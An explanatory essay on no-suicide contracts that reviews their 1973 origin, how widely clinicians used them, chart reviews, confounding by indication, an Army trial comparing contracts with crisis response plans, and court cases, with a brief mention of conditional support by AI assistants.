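# No-suicide contracts and support made conditional on compliance: the clinical evidence, and what it implies for AI assistants

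## What a no-suicide contract is and how it spread

A no-suicide contract is a spoken or written promise that a suicidal person makes to a clinician not to harm themselves, usually for a stated period. Clinicians also call it a no-harm contract, a suicide-prevention contract or a contract for safety. The practice began in American outpatient psychotherapy in the 1970s and later spread to psychiatric wards, emergency departments, schools and telephone crisis lines. The contract is a form of conditional support if discharge or another part of the person's care depends on the promise. Conditional support is help that continues only if the person first promises, discloses or does something. An AI assistant's support is also conditional if its designer makes it stop talking to a suicidal user until that user contacts a crisis line.

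A no-suicide contract is usually made in an interview, after a patient has told a therapist, nurse or school counsellor about thoughts of suicide. *No-Suicide Contracts with Suicidal Youth* (Hansen, Heath and colleagues, 2012) describes a written contract that opens with a statement that the person will not attempt suicide or harm themselves in any way. The two parties agree on how long the contract will last. The clinician lists emergency numbers, and together they write down what the person will do if the thoughts get stronger. Both sign, and each keeps a copy.

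Many contracts are much simpler than that. In *No-suicide contracts*, Roberts describes an elderly retired man with depression and suicidal thoughts who told his psychiatrist that he would contact her, his wife or emergency services if the thoughts got worse. Roberts counts this as a no-suicide contract under the accepted clinical definition, although nobody signed anything. Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner (2006), in *The Case Against No-Suicide Contracts*, found no standard definition and no agreement on whether a contract must be in writing. The elements that did recur were an explicit statement about not harming oneself, a duration, a plan for a crisis that threatens the agreement, and the responsibilities of each side. When two clinicians both report "contracting" with a patient, one may have asked a single question and the other may have spent half an hour on a plan.

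### Some basics about suicide and crisis care

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Far more people have such thoughts than attempt suicide, and far more attempt it than die. In a 2009 survey of American high-school students that Hansen and colleagues cite, 13.8% had seriously considered suicide in the past year, 10.9% had made a plan and 6.3% had made an attempt. Psychiatric Times' *Incorporating Safety Plans in Outpatient Psychiatric Practice* (2025) puts the US suicide rate for 2022 at 14.2 per 100,000 people, or about 49,500 deaths. MSD Manuals' *Suicidal Behavior* puts worldwide deaths at over 720,000 a year.

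Although these numbers are large for a society, they are too small for most trials to show whether a treatment prevents suicide. Even in psychiatric hospitals, where the risk is many times higher, the average is 650 suicides per 100,000 patients, a figure cited in *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* (Chammas, Januel and Bouaziz, 2022). In a trial with 500 such patients in each of two groups, about three deaths would be expected per group. A treatment that halved the risk would prevent one or two of them, and chance alone easily produces a difference of that size. Most studies therefore count attempts, self-harm or ideation instead.

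Suicide is also hard to predict because it is rare. Chammas and colleagues report an estimate that only 1.4% of the hospital patients whom staff rate as "high risk" go on to die by suicide. A clinician deciding whether someone can go home therefore has little evidence to rely on, which partly explains the appeal of a direct promise.

A crisis line is a telephone, text or chat service that people in distress can reach at short notice, often without giving a name. The person who answers listens, asks about suicide, helps the caller get through the next hours and may suggest further help. Many lines can send emergency services if the caller seems to be in immediate danger.

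Disclosure, which means telling another person or a service about suicidal thoughts or acts, can also lead to unwanted hospital care. Most countries have laws that allow the detention of a suicidal person whose judgment seems impaired, but clinicians have no fixed threshold for using them. The primary-care clinicians interviewed for *It's so scary, and you're so alone with it* said that they could not base the decision to send a patient to acute care on a screening score, and that they weighed physical safety against the patient's autonomy. Some advice firmly favours safety. *A Date With Death* (1998), an article about patients who name a time or condition for their own suicide, recommends that therapists explore the statement and also "readily use involuntary commitment". The clinician who asks for a promise can therefore often help to keep the patient in hospital, and many patients know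 this.

### The 1973 procedure

Rudd and colleagues trace the general idea to advice that Ewalt published in 1967, but the wording clinicians came to use is from *No-Suicide Decisions* (Drye, Goulding and Goulding, 1973). Robert Drye, a psychiatrist, worked with Robert and Mary Goulding at a group and family therapy institute in California. *No-Suicide Decisions* described a quick way for both a patient and an evaluator to find out how great the risk of suicide was.

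The clinician first asked about self-destructive thoughts and fantasies, then asked the patient to say, "No matter what happens, I will not kill myself, accidentally or on purpose ..." The patient then described their inner response to the sentence. Any objection or qualification counted as a sign of risk. Goin, president of the American Psychiatric Association, recounted in *The "Suicide-Prevention Contract"* (2003) that if a patient could not agree in full, the clinician asked what change would make the sentence acceptable, such as replacing "at any time" with two weeks or one hour. The reply showed how long the patient was willing to stay alive without reservation, so the clinician could plan care accordingly and repeat the question during treatment.

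The contract's inventors called the result a decision rather than a promise to the evaluator. According to Roberts, they chose "I will" over "I promise" because "I promise" sounded to them like a child's empty reply to a demanding parent.

This makes the procedure a test. When a patient hesitates over the sentence, the clinician learns what the test was meant to find out. If the sentence is treated as a pledge, the same hesitation is a failure to reach agreement, and both patient and clinician have a reason to get past it. The test also depends on their relationship, because the patient has to trust the clinician enough to admit a reservation. Hoffman (2013), in *Contracting for Safety*, names the long-term relationship between patient and clinician as a key part of the original method.

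Drye objected to the later use of the procedure. In *No Suicide Decision*, a letter to the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association, Drye (2005) wrote that it "is not a contract" and that he entirely agreed with the cautions against contracts. He was right about the procedure, but the 1973 article left room for the later use. Its abstract describes the method as simple, rapid and successful in various settings with seriously ill patients, and does not limit it to long-standing therapy. Later reviewers found the figures behind this claim too thin. Roberts also quotes Drye and his two colleagues as believing that the only therapeutic contracts likely to bring change were those the patient developed himself. They were already using the word "contract", even if they meant something that a printed form does not provide.

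### From test to pledge

Nursing took up the idea early. Twiname (1981), in *No-suicide contract for nurses*, was the first to suggest contracts with patients the clinician did not already know. Twiname warned against using them in place of a risk assessment, but their purpose had already moved far from what it was in 1973, when a patient's wish to change the wording was itself the finding. Twiname observed that patients often try to make the duration or wording vaguer, and advised nurses to try to get agreement to specific times or conditions.

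Changes in American hospitals also encouraged the use of contracts. *The suicide prevention contract* (Simon, 1999) linked the growing reliance on them to managed care, the system in which insurers control which treatments and how many hospital days they will pay for. In *No-Suicide Contracts as a Suicide Prevention Strategy* (2007), the Minnesota psychiatrist Jerome Kroll wrote that average psychiatric stays had shrunk to between three and seven days, too short for much of a relationship to form. He noted that some wards included a no-suicide contract in the papers patients sign on admission, along with the laundry list, smoking policy and meal schedule, when patients and staff were still essentially strangers.

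The phrase "contracts for safety" became shorthand in medical records, and some staff treated it much like a laboratory result. A patient who could "contract" for safety at home might be sent home, while one who could do so only in the hospital might be admitted without close observation. Hoffman found the term "contract for safety" in 44 incident reports that Pennsylvania health facilities filed between 2004 and 2012. The facilities were using contracts on inpatient wards, in drug and alcohol units and in emergency departments. The American Psychiatric Association's 2003 guideline, which Goin quotes, had recommended against contracts in emergency settings and with newly admitted or unknown inpatients.

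Schools and telephone services also adopted the practice, and sometimes attached explicit consequences to giving or refusing the promise. Hansen and colleagues reproduce advice that the National Association of School Psychologists issued in 2002. If a student refused to sign, the school was to raise the student's risk rating to high immediately and supervise the student until a parent could take them for psychiatric evaluation. Kroll describes a rural crisis line whose counsellors could not end a suicide call until the caller had given a no-suicide promise. One patient began calling three or four evenings a week and would keep the counsellor on the line for an hour or two before agreeing.

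By the end of the 1990s, a professional could be disciplined for not obtaining a no-suicide contract. Kroll had heard that the Minnesota Board of Psychology had censured a psychologist for failing to obtain one from a patient who threatened suicide but made no attempt. Curious about the board's reasoning, he decided to find out what his colleagues did in practice.

### How common contracts became

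Kroll (2000), in *Use of No-Suicide Contracts by Psychiatrists in Minnesota*, mailed a postcard questionnaire to 514 psychiatrists and got 267 replies. Of the respondents, 152 (57%) used contracts. Among these users, 62% relied on spoken contracts alone, and 71% used contracts only with selected patients. Contracts were most common among psychiatrists within five years of finishing their training, 76% of whom used them, compared with 50% of those with eleven or more years in practice. More than four in ten respondents did not use contracts at all, so the practice was not a settled standard of care, whatever the board in Minnesota believed.

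Other surveys found higher figures. In 1998 Miller and colleagues surveyed 112 faculty members at Harvard Medical School, where 61% of the psychiatrists and 83% of the psychologists said they used contracts frequently. In *No-Suicide Contracts to Prevent Suicidal Behavior in Inpatient Psychiatric Settings*, Drew surveyed hospitals rather than individual clinicians and found that 66 of 84 in Ohio (79%) used contracts. Nurses negotiated them in all but one. Only 15% of the hospitals using contracts had preprinted forms, so the admission-packet document Kroll complained of was probably not typical, at least in Ohio. Most hospitals sought a contract after a patient had voiced suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves. This affects any comparison of patients with and without contracts, because staff were already worried about the patients who had them.

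Edwards and Sachmann (2010), in *No-suicide contracts, no-suicide agreements, and no-suicide assurances*, separated three practices that earlier surveys had tended to group together. Among 420 mental health practitioners, 85% had used verbal assurances, 76% verbal agreements and 37% written contracts. Only 31% of the people they approached sent valid replies, so the figures may overstate use if practitioners who used these practices were more likely to respond. Still, the differences between the figures show how much a survey's result depends on how "contract" is defined.

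The best figure for work with young people has the same problem. Hansen and colleagues gave questionnaires to people attending a youth suicide prevention conference in Utah in 2010. Of 196 professionals who had worked with suicidal youth, 99 (50.5%) had made a contract. But the question gave "safety plan" as another name for a contract. A safety plan is a list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts that the person helps to write, and it need not contain a promise, so some of the 99 may never have asked for one. Only eight of all 229 respondents knew of a written policy on contracts where they worked.

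Safety plans have since replaced contracts in most professional guidance. Practice has been slower to change, and 37% of respondents in *Health Professionals Facing Suicidal Patients* still considered using written contracts.

### Why clinicians liked them

Clinicians had better reasons for using contracts than critics sometimes acknowledge. Asking for a promise can tell a patient that somebody wants them to live, and it gives patient and clinician a common aim. Supporters also argued that it could restore some sense of control to a person who felt they had none. The 1973 paper described a benefit in sharing responsibility with the patient, so that the clinician no longer carried all of it. Kroll, who thought contracts did little to prevent suicide, attributed their continued use partly to the hope that a patient's tie to another person might prevent a suicide at the critical moment.

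The Utah professionals gave similar reasons in their own words. Of the 177 who explained their view of contracts, 75 wrote about trust in contracts or the structure they provide. Most of the 75 wrote about the young person's commitment and accountability, but 21 valued the step-by-step guidance a contract gave the adult. Another 32 wrote about rapport and open communication, and a few of them said the contract could start an honest conversation about suicide.

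Davis and colleagues asked 135 people admitted to a psychiatric hospital for suicidal ideation about no-suicide contracts. Most rated them positively, though those with several past attempts found them less helpful. But McMyler and Pryjmachuk (2008) reviewed the wider literature in *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?* and reported strong opposition from both service users and nurses.

Fear was another reason clinicians used contracts. An essay in Psychiatric Times calls the arrangement "a contract for comfort", meaning the clinician's comfort, and *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* describes contracts as one of the things anxious clinicians turn to when they fear misjudging a patient's risk. Some also hoped that a contract would protect them in court. Such motives could help explain why, in Kroll's survey, 35 of the 152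 psychiatrists who used contracts (23%) did so even though they did not think them helpful.

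## Does signing a contract reduce suicidal behaviour?

No published trial seems to compare suicidal patients who make a no-suicide contract with similar patients who receive the same care without one. The evidence on outcomes consists of an informal survey from 1973, a few reviews of hospital charts, a study of crisis-line callers, some questionnaires about what patients and students think of contracts, and one randomised trial comparing a contract with a written plan. None of this gives good reason to believe that contracts prevent suicidal behaviour. It is harder to tell whether they cause any, because the hospital figures that make contracts look dangerous could be much the same if contracts had no effect.

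### The 1973 figures

The first claim that the method worked came from people who used it. In the fullest later account of *No-Suicide Decisions*, 31 counsellors reported on 266 seriously suicidal patients. They recalled 20 suicides or serious attempts among patients they had not assessed with the no-suicide decision, and 4 among those they had.

The counts of 20 and 4 differ fivefold, but the rates can't be compared because the account does not give the number of patients in each group. If the counsellors had used the procedure with half of the 266 patients, the rates would be 15% without it and 3% with it. If they had used it with only 44 patients, both rates would be 9%.

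Even if the missing numbers were available, the survey would be weak evidence. The counsellors chose which patients to assess this way, and patients too disturbed or unwilling to complete the assessment would have ended up in the other group. Patients who expressed reservations were also supposed to receive closer care, so a real drop in attempts might have come from that care. And the counsellors were using the original assessment rather than the later pledge.

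Later papers disagree on what the article reported. Roberts quotes a 100% success rate with "approximately 600 patients", while Rudd and colleagues describe a statement that Drye and the Gouldings never experienced a suicide in over 600 cases. The figures may describe different groups, perhaps the three clinicians' own patients and the counsellors' patients. The 100% may also refer to success in judging risk rather than in preventing deaths. The article's abstract contains no numbers that would resolve the discrepancy.

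Drye also wrote in his 2005 letter that four deaths had been reported in more than 30 years of international use of the procedure, data he had presented at a workshop the year before. The letter does not say how he learned of the deaths or how many patients had gone through the procedure, so the death rate cannot be calculated.

### What hospital charts show

Busch and colleagues read the charts of 14 inpatients who had died by suicide or made serious attempts, and found that 7 had made informal no-harm agreements with staff. Ten years later they reported on 76 patients who had died by suicide while in hospital, 28% of whom had made some form of contract. Chammas and colleagues add that 77% of the 76 had denied suicidal thoughts at their last interview.

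These two series show that a contract does not prove a patient is safe. They cannot show whether contracts change the risk, because they include only deaths and serious attempts. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the other patients on the same wards had contracts. If half of them did, the 28% figure among the dead would be evidence in favour of contracts, but if only a tenth did, it would be evidence against them.

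Rudd and colleagues include among their evidence a figure from the Minnesota postcard survey that has a similar gap. In that survey, 41% of the psychiatrists who used contracts had had a patient die by suicide or make a serious attempt while under one. The survey did not collect the same information from psychiatrists who did not use contracts, so the two groups cannot be compared. A psychiatrist who has made contracts with hundreds of suicidal patients may well have had one such case even if contracts help.

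Drew did have a comparison group. She reviewed 650 medical records from the adult psychiatric units of two general hospitals in northeastern Ohio. Of the patients who had harmed themselves, 65% had contracts. In two separate analyses, patients with contracts were five to seven times more likely to harm themselves than patients without. Drew thought it more likely that the patients at highest risk were the ones who had contracts than that contracts had caused the self-harm. She also found no sign that contracts protected patients.

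Drew found that 65% of the patients who harmed themselves had contracts. The share of patients with contracts who went on to harm themselves is a separate number, and it could be very small. Rudd and colleagues cite Drew when they suggest that patients break these agreements more often than they honour them, but her 65% figure doesn't show this.

### Confounding by indication

Epidemiologists call the problem Drew saw in her own data confounding by indication. A measure can falsely appear to cause harm or benefit because it is given mostly to people already at higher risk. For example, people who have recently seen a cardiologist have more heart attacks than people who have not, because people with heart problems are more likely to see one.

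An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a group of hospitals has 200 high-risk patients, of whom 10% harm themselves, and 800 low-risk patients, of whom 1% do. Staff worry more about the high-risk patients and obtain contracts from 80% of them, but from only 20% of the others. Suppose also that the contracts don't change anyone's risk.

| | Patients with a contract | Of these, harm themselves | Patients without a contract | Of these, harm themselves |
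|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (200) | 160 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Low risk (800) | 160 | 1.6 | 640 | 6.4 |
| All (1,000) | 320 | 17.6 (5.5%) | 680 | 10.4 (1.5%) |

Within each risk group, the contract makes no difference. In the totals, however, self-harm is more than three times as common among patients with contracts (5.5%) as among those without (1.5%), because half of the patients with contracts are at high risk, compared with about 6% of those without. In this example, 63% of the patients who harm themselves have contracts, close to Drew's 65%, even though more than 94% of the patients with contracts do not harm themselves.

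Drew's ratios can arise without extreme assumptions. If 20% of the high-risk patients harm themselves instead of 10%, the apparent danger of having a contract rises to about five times that of not having one. If staff also get contracts from 90% of the high-risk patients, it rises to seven times.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. If the contract in the table halved the risk of everyone who made one, 2.75% of patients with contracts would still harm themselves, compared with 1.5% of the others, so the contract would look harmful. Drew's finding is therefore compatible with contracts being harmful, ineffective or somewhat helpful.

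Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing patients with similar recorded risk, but staff also react to things they may never write down, such as a patient's manner or a worried call from a relative. Bias can also make contracts look protective, if the patients most determined to die refuse to make one and so end up in the comparison group. The one favourable hospital result, a before-and-after comparison on a children's and adolescents' unit in Utah, is based on eight incidents in six years.

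### Callers, patients and students

Mishara and Daigle studied how telephone workers at two Canadian suicide prevention centres dealt with callers. The workers made some form of contract with 68% of callers, and callers upheld 54% of the contracts. The contracts included a follow-up call with the centre, and Mishara and Daigle counted a contract as upheld only if the caller completed that call. A caller who felt better and saw no reason to talk again would count as having broken the contract, just like one who had attempted suicide. Rudd and colleagues take the result to mean that only 54% of verbal agreements held, but the number of callers who kept themselves safe is unknown.

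Boehm and Campbell studied five and a half years of calls to a telephone service on which teenagers supported other teenagers. Most of those who called about suicide agreed to a no-suicide contract. The service traced a call if the caller seemed to be at risk and would not agree. It traced 8 of 223 calls during the period for which it kept a record of tracing. Boehm and Campbell did not find out whether the callers who agreed to a contract kept to it.

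Davis and colleagues asked inpatients what they thought of contracts and got mostly favourable ratings. The ratings did not vary with age, sex, level of risk on admission or how prone a patient was to give socially desirable answers. This last result matters because patients in a hospital have reason to please the staff. Patients with several past attempts rated contracts less favourably. Davis and colleagues thought that these patients tend to be more severely ill and might take a dim view of any treatment. Some may also have been judging contracts from experience, having made one before and attempted suicide anyway.

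Bartlett, in *The Efficacy of No-Suicide Contracts With Clients in Counseling*, got a much worse result from outpatients. Clients of two facilities who said they had expressed suicidal thoughts or acted on them during their counselling rated no-suicide contracts the least effective of 22 treatment methods.

Bartlett's clients may have differed from the inpatients because they were asked to compare contracts with 21 other things. Buelow and Range found both attitudes in the same group of college students. In that group, 82% recommended using a contract with a suicidal person, but the students collectively rated contracts lowest among the factors likely to prevent suicide. They also preferred the most detailed of three sample contracts. The 40% who had once been suicidal, on average three and a half years earlier, held much the same views as the rest. High-school students who considered a hypothetical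 case mildly favoured adding an agreement to therapy, but many of those invited did not reply.

Psychologists surveyed by Davidson and colleagues considered contracts helpful for moderately suicidal patients and less helpful for those who were mildly or severely suicidal. They thought contracts were suitable for adults and adolescents but not for children.

Most people in these surveys seem to regard a contract as better than nothing but worse than most of the alternatives. Their opinions are relevant to whether patients will accept a contract, but they are poor evidence of whether contracts prevent suicide, especially because the surveys cannot include patients who died after making one.

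### The Army trial

Researchers long doubted that a randomised trial of contracts was possible, because patients would know whether they had made a promise, and withholding a common precaution from suicidal people seemed unethical. Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk*, avoided the ethical problem by comparing the contract with something they expected to work better. To deal with the other problem, they told participants only that they would receive one of three common interventions, and referred to these by number.

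The participants were 97 active-duty soldiers who had come for an emergency mental-health appointment at Fort Carson in Colorado. All had thought about suicide in the past week or had ever attempted it. A computer assigned 32 to a contract for safety, 32 to a standard crisis response plan and 33 to an enhanced one. A crisis response plan is a short safety plan that the person usually writes on an index card.

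Four social workers delivered all three interventions. Each intervention included a risk assessment, a supportive conversation about recent stresses, contact details for crisis services and a referral for treatment. In the contract group, the social worker wrote the contact details on a card and asked the soldier whether they thought they could keep themselves safe if they went home that day.

The contract consisted only of that question. The soldiers signed nothing and did not have to say they would stay alive. Bryan and colleagues chose this version after asking local clinicians what they usually did, so it probably reflects ordinary practice at the base, but it is much milder than the 1973 sentence or a written pledge. Help did not depend on the answer. An on-call clinician decided whether to admit each soldier to hospital without knowing which group the soldier was in.

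In the two plan groups, the social worker left this question out. Instead, the soldier and the social worker identified warning signs of a crisis, things the soldier could do alone to feel less distressed, and friends or relatives to contact. The soldier wrote these on the card. Soldiers in the enhanced group also talked about their reasons for living and wrote those on the back. An evaluator who did not know which group each soldier was in interviewed the soldiers by telephone one, three and six months later. About a quarter of the soldiers dropped out.

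| | Contract | Standard plan | Enhanced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 32 | 32 | 33 |
| Two or more earlier attempts | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Average ideation score at the start | 17.0 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Average ideation score at six months | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Attempted suicide within six months | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Five soldiers in the contract group attempted suicide, compared with three in the two plan groups combined. One of the three, a soldier with an enhanced plan, died. After allowing for drop-outs, Bryan and colleagues estimated that 19% of soldiers with a contract and 5% of those with a plan had made an attempt. Soldiers with a plan attempted suicide at about a quarter of the rate of soldiers with a contract (hazard ratio 0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.96). The interval is wide, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 94%.

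Eight attempts are very few to base a conclusion on. Fisher's exact test, ignoring timing and drop-outs, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for 5 in 32 versus 3 in 65, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Soldiers in the contract group also had more severe suicidal ideation on average at the start, which could account for some of their later attempts. When Bryan and colleagues adjusted for this, the hazard ratio moved only to 0.29, but the confidence interval widened to between 0.06 and 1.18. Because that interval included 1, which would mean no difference, the result was no longer statistically significant.

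Besides the imbalance in ideation, 41% of the soldiers in the contract group had attempted suicide at least twice before, compared with 26% of those who received a plan. *Effect of Crisis Response Planning on Patient Mood and Clinician Decision Making* (2017), a second report on the trial by Bryan, Mintz, Clemans and colleagues, gives average scores for post-traumatic stress at the start of 57.7 in the contract group and 47.8 and 45.3 in the plan groups. The contract group was also more depressed. Randomisation removes confounding by indication, but chance can easily produce differences like these in groups of about 30 people.

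Bryan and colleagues had planned a much larger trial, with 360 soldiers, but an ethics board suspended recruitment for a year after staff changes at the site. They had calculated that 96 soldiers would be enough to compare the plans with the contract, and that 360 were needed only to compare the two plans with each other. The figure of 96 looks optimistic, because a trial of this kind with twice as many people in one group as in the other needs more than 70 suicide attempts in total for an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate. Small trials reach statistical significance only when the observed effect is very large, so their significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect.

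*Self-harm and suicide in adults*, a British critique of safety planning, includes the Army trial among studies whose results it calls unconvincing and hard to apply to people who self-harm in the UK. Two of the trial's investigators, Bryan and Rudd, disclose that they earn money from training clinicians in crisis response plans. The social workers knew which intervention they were giving and may have put more effort into the plans.

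Still, several other results also favour plans over contracts. Attempts were more common with a contract both before and after the year's gap in recruitment. Suicidal ideation fell faster in the plan groups over the six months, although at three months the standard-plan group was doing slightly worse than the contract group. Soldiers with plans also spent fewer days in psychiatric hospital during the follow-up. The trial is reasonable evidence that writing a plan with a suicidal person works better than asking whether they can keep themselves safe, though how much better is very uncertain.

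The trial cannot show whether a contract is better than nothing, worse or no different, because no group received the same care with neither a contract nor a plan. If 19% of the soldiers in such a group had attempted suicide, the same rate as in the contract group, the contract would have made no difference. If 25% had, it would have helped, though less than a plan, and if 10% had, it would have done harm.

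The closest thing to a direct check for harm is the mood ratings that soldiers gave just before and after the intervention. In the contract group, the average urge to kill oneself rose from 29.3 to 31.5 out of 100, a change well within the margin of error. It fell by about five points in each plan group. Most of the contract group's other ratings improved slightly.

### Reviews and guidelines

For two decades, reviewers have found little or no evidence that no-suicide contracts work. In 2006, Rudd and colleagues found no empirical support for their effectiveness. *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?* reported a lack of quantitative evidence two years later. Garbacka and Bzowska (2024), in *Suicide planning type interventions as an evidence based alternative for no-suicide contracts*, also found too little evidence, though they allowed that contracts may work for some individuals. These reviews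 draw largely on the same few studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Professional guidance has been somewhat more varied. In its 2003 guideline, as Goin quotes it, the American Psychiatric Association acknowledged that contracts were common but warned clinicians not to substitute them for a careful assessment or to treat a patient's willingness to make one as a sign that the patient could go home. It advised against them for patients who were agitated, psychotic, impulsive or intoxicated. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry was more favourable, supporting contracts as an aid to assessment and suggesting that they might strengthen a family's commitment to treatment, but it also warned that they could lead clinicians to underestimate risk.

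Fiedorowicz, Weldon and Bergus later gave blunter advice, telling family doctors to avoid "no harm" contracts, which they call controversial and lacking in demonstrated effectiveness. They grade this advice B, the middle of three grades, meaning the evidence for it is limited or inconsistent. In 2016 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommended crisis response plans and safety plans as alternatives. Bryan and colleagues point out that this support for crisis response plans rested largely on clinicians' beliefs, because nobody had yet tested the plans in a trial.

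Some authors say that contracts may even be dangerous. Roberts cites a 2007 review that found no data supporting contracts and some data suggesting that they might cause harm. Among the outcome studies, Drew's figures point most clearly to harm, but confounding by indication alone could produce them.

The rest of the case for harm is about how contracts might cause it. The review *Safety Planning* warns that a contract imposed in an authoritarian way can make a patient feel coerced and can damage the therapeutic alliance, the trust and shared purpose between patient and clinician. Patients may then hide a wish to die for fear of disappointing the clinician. Goin worried that a contract gives psychiatrists a false sense of security and makes them less watchful. These mechanisms are plausible, but none of the outcome studies measured whether they lead to more attempts or deaths.

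There is no good evidence that contracts help, and some evidence that a plan works better. It therefore makes sense for clinicians to spend the time on a plan, even without proof that contracts do harm. The claim that contracts make suicide more likely needs stronger evidence, such as a trial in which patients with a contract fared worse than similar patients who received the same care without one.

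## What a promise tells the clinician, and the courts

The 1973 procedure was meant to help clinicians judge a patient's risk, and the patient's answer might still do that even if a no-suicide contract prevents nothing. How much the answer helps depends on why patients agree. Someone who feels safe will agree, but so may someone who is unsure and knows that refusing could mean a longer stay. Kroll points out in Psychiatric Times that a person who has decided on suicide may also agree, so that nobody interferes.

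Several authors think a refusal is more informative than a promise. Refusing usually has unwelcome consequences, so a person who refuses probably has a reason, and the clinician can no longer feel falsely reassured. Kroll accepts that some patients refuse because they want the clinician to know how serious they are, and says it would be negligent not to act on that. But he doubts the argument's assumption that a suicidal person would be too scrupulous to make a promise they didn't mean to keep. Patients also refuse because they resent being controlled or want to test the relationship, so a refusal, in his words, "still leaves the clinician guessing".

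### A worked example

Suppose a service asks 1,000 patients to sign a contract, and 20 of them will later attempt suicide. In this invented example, 14 of those 20 sign, as do 882 of the other 980.

| | Sign | Refuse | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attempt suicide | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Will not | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Total | 896 | 104 | 1,000 |
| Share who will attempt | 1.6% | 5.8% | 2.0% |

Before asking patients to sign, the clinician estimates each one's risk of attempting suicide at 2.0%. A signature lowers the estimate only to 1.6%, because most patients sign whether or not they will attempt suicide (70% of those who will and 90% of those who won't). A refusal raises it to 5.8%, because patients who will attempt suicide are three times as likely to refuse (30% against 10%).

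Refusal is therefore more informative than agreement here, but still a poor basis for deciding whom to admit. If the service admitted everyone who refused and sent everyone else home, it would admit 98 people who were not going to attempt suicide and send home 14 of the 20 who were.

The answer can lose even this value once patients know what happens if they refuse. Suppose refusing now leads to a hospital stay, and four of the six high-risk patients who would have refused sign to avoid it. Then 18 of the 900 patients who sign will attempt suicide, as will 2 of the 100 who refuse. The risk is 2% in both groups, so the clinician learns nothing about a patient's risk from the answer.

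Nobody seems to know the real percentages. The hospital studies compared patients with and without contracts, but those without one may have refused to sign or never been asked. A clinician who has already asked about plans and past attempts may also learn less from the promise than the table suggests, because a patient who refuses to sign may already have described a plan.

### False reassurance

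Critics often say that once staff have a promise, they may accept it in place of a proper assessment, or assess the patient well and then watch them less closely. Simon described a contract as an event and risk assessment as a process. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so a promise made on admission is weak evidence of how the patient feels three days later.

There is little direct evidence that staff become less vigilant once a patient has agreed to a contract. Hoffman found eight Pennsylvania incident reports in which a patient contracted for safety and then harmed themselves, in one case immediately afterwards. Like the chart reviews, these reports give no failure rate, and they do not show that anyone had stopped watching. Hoffman relies on earlier literature for the claim that contracts lower vigilance. No study seems to have measured whether staff check less often on patients with contracts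 than on similar patients without them.

The evidence that promises replace other care is slightly better. Hoffman summarises an interview study of crisis-team nurses and patients, which found that clinicians used contracts to protect themselves from liability and to make up for scarce mental health services. The study also found a lack of formal training.

A contract can be used alongside a risk assessment rather than in place of one, as it was in the Army trial. False reassurance is a sensible worry, and the worked example shows why it would be dangerous, but the claim that it is common rests mainly on expert opinion.

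### Capacity to agree

Some patients lack the capacity to make a promise. Capacity is the ability to understand a decision and its consequences and to make a choice. The law presumes that adults have it, but psychosis, intoxication or very severe depression can temporarily remove it.

Kroll considers contracts untrustworthy for patients with schizophrenia whose suicidal impulses may come from psychosis, and for alcoholic patients, who act on impulse and lose their judgment when drunk. He says the same of patients with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships, because asking them for a promise can easily become a struggle for control. These are clinical judgments, and he cites no study that compares contracts across diagnoses.

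A patient who has capacity when signing may still be unable to keep the promise later. A man may understand and agree to it while sober, then be drunk when the crisis comes. A severely depressed patient may understand it but feel too hopeless to call anyone. Hoffman also notes a concern that some patients cannot take on extra responsibility at such a time.

Many American states do not let minors consent to psychiatric admission or medication without a guardian, so it would be strange to treat a minor's signature on a no-suicide contract as a safeguard. Adolescents also often attempt suicide on impulse, which leaves little time for a promise to have any effect.

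### What courts have made of the promise

Many clinicians once believed that recording a contract would protect them if a patient died and the family sued. Behnke (2000) explains in *Suicide, Contributory Negligence, and the Idea of Individual Autonomy* that to win such a case, the family must prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The patient's promise does not settle whether the clinician's assessment and treatment were competent.

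In each of the four best-known cases involving a death, the patient had promised to contact someone or return to hospital if the suicidal thoughts came back. The courts therefore had little reason to consider a promise only to stay alive.

In *Stepakoff v. Kantar* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld a verdict for a psychiatrist who believed he had a "solid pact" with a patient he considered potentially suicidal. The patient was to contact him if he felt suicidal. In February 1975, just before the psychiatrist was to go away for the weekend, the patient's wife told the patient to leave their home. The psychiatrist held an emergency meeting with him and considered committing him to hospital, but decided not to. He made a plan for the weekend, arranged for a colleague to cover and promised to telephone each night. He also dictated a note that there was "a question of whether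 he will make it over the weekend".

On the Saturday, the patient told the covering psychiatrist that he did not intend to kill himself. His own psychiatrist telephoned him that night and thought he was doing well. Police found the patient dead the next day. One expert told the jury that the psychiatrist should have hospitalised the patient, and another said that the patient did not meet the legal requirements for it. The jury found the psychiatrist not negligent. The appeal was mainly about the judge's instructions to the jury, and the court held that the right standard was the care and skill of the average psychiatrist. The appeal judges mentioned the pact in their account of the facts but did not rule on it. The verdict may owe more to everything else the psychiatrist did that weekend than to the pact.

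A patient's hesitation over the promise was the central issue in *Durney v. Terk*, which the New York Appellate Division decided in 2007. A hospital had treated the patient for major depression and suicidal ideation, and was discharging him to an intensive outpatient programme that would start a week later. At the discharge meeting he agreed to tell someone if his suicidal thoughts returned or he began to feel unsafe. His wife later testified that he had "hesitated" when asked to make this agreement with her. He died the day before the programme was due to start.

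The jury accepted the discharge plan but found the hospital at fault for not re-evaluating him after the hesitation. The appeal judges unanimously threw out the verdict and dismissed the case. They held that doctors are not liable for a mere error of professional judgment. They also noted that the wife had never told the staff what she saw, that there was no evidence anyone else had noticed it, and that her expert had not shown that further questions would have changed the treatment. Drye and the Gouldings would have treated the hesitation as a warning, but the wife conceded that attaching significance to it alone would require conjecture.

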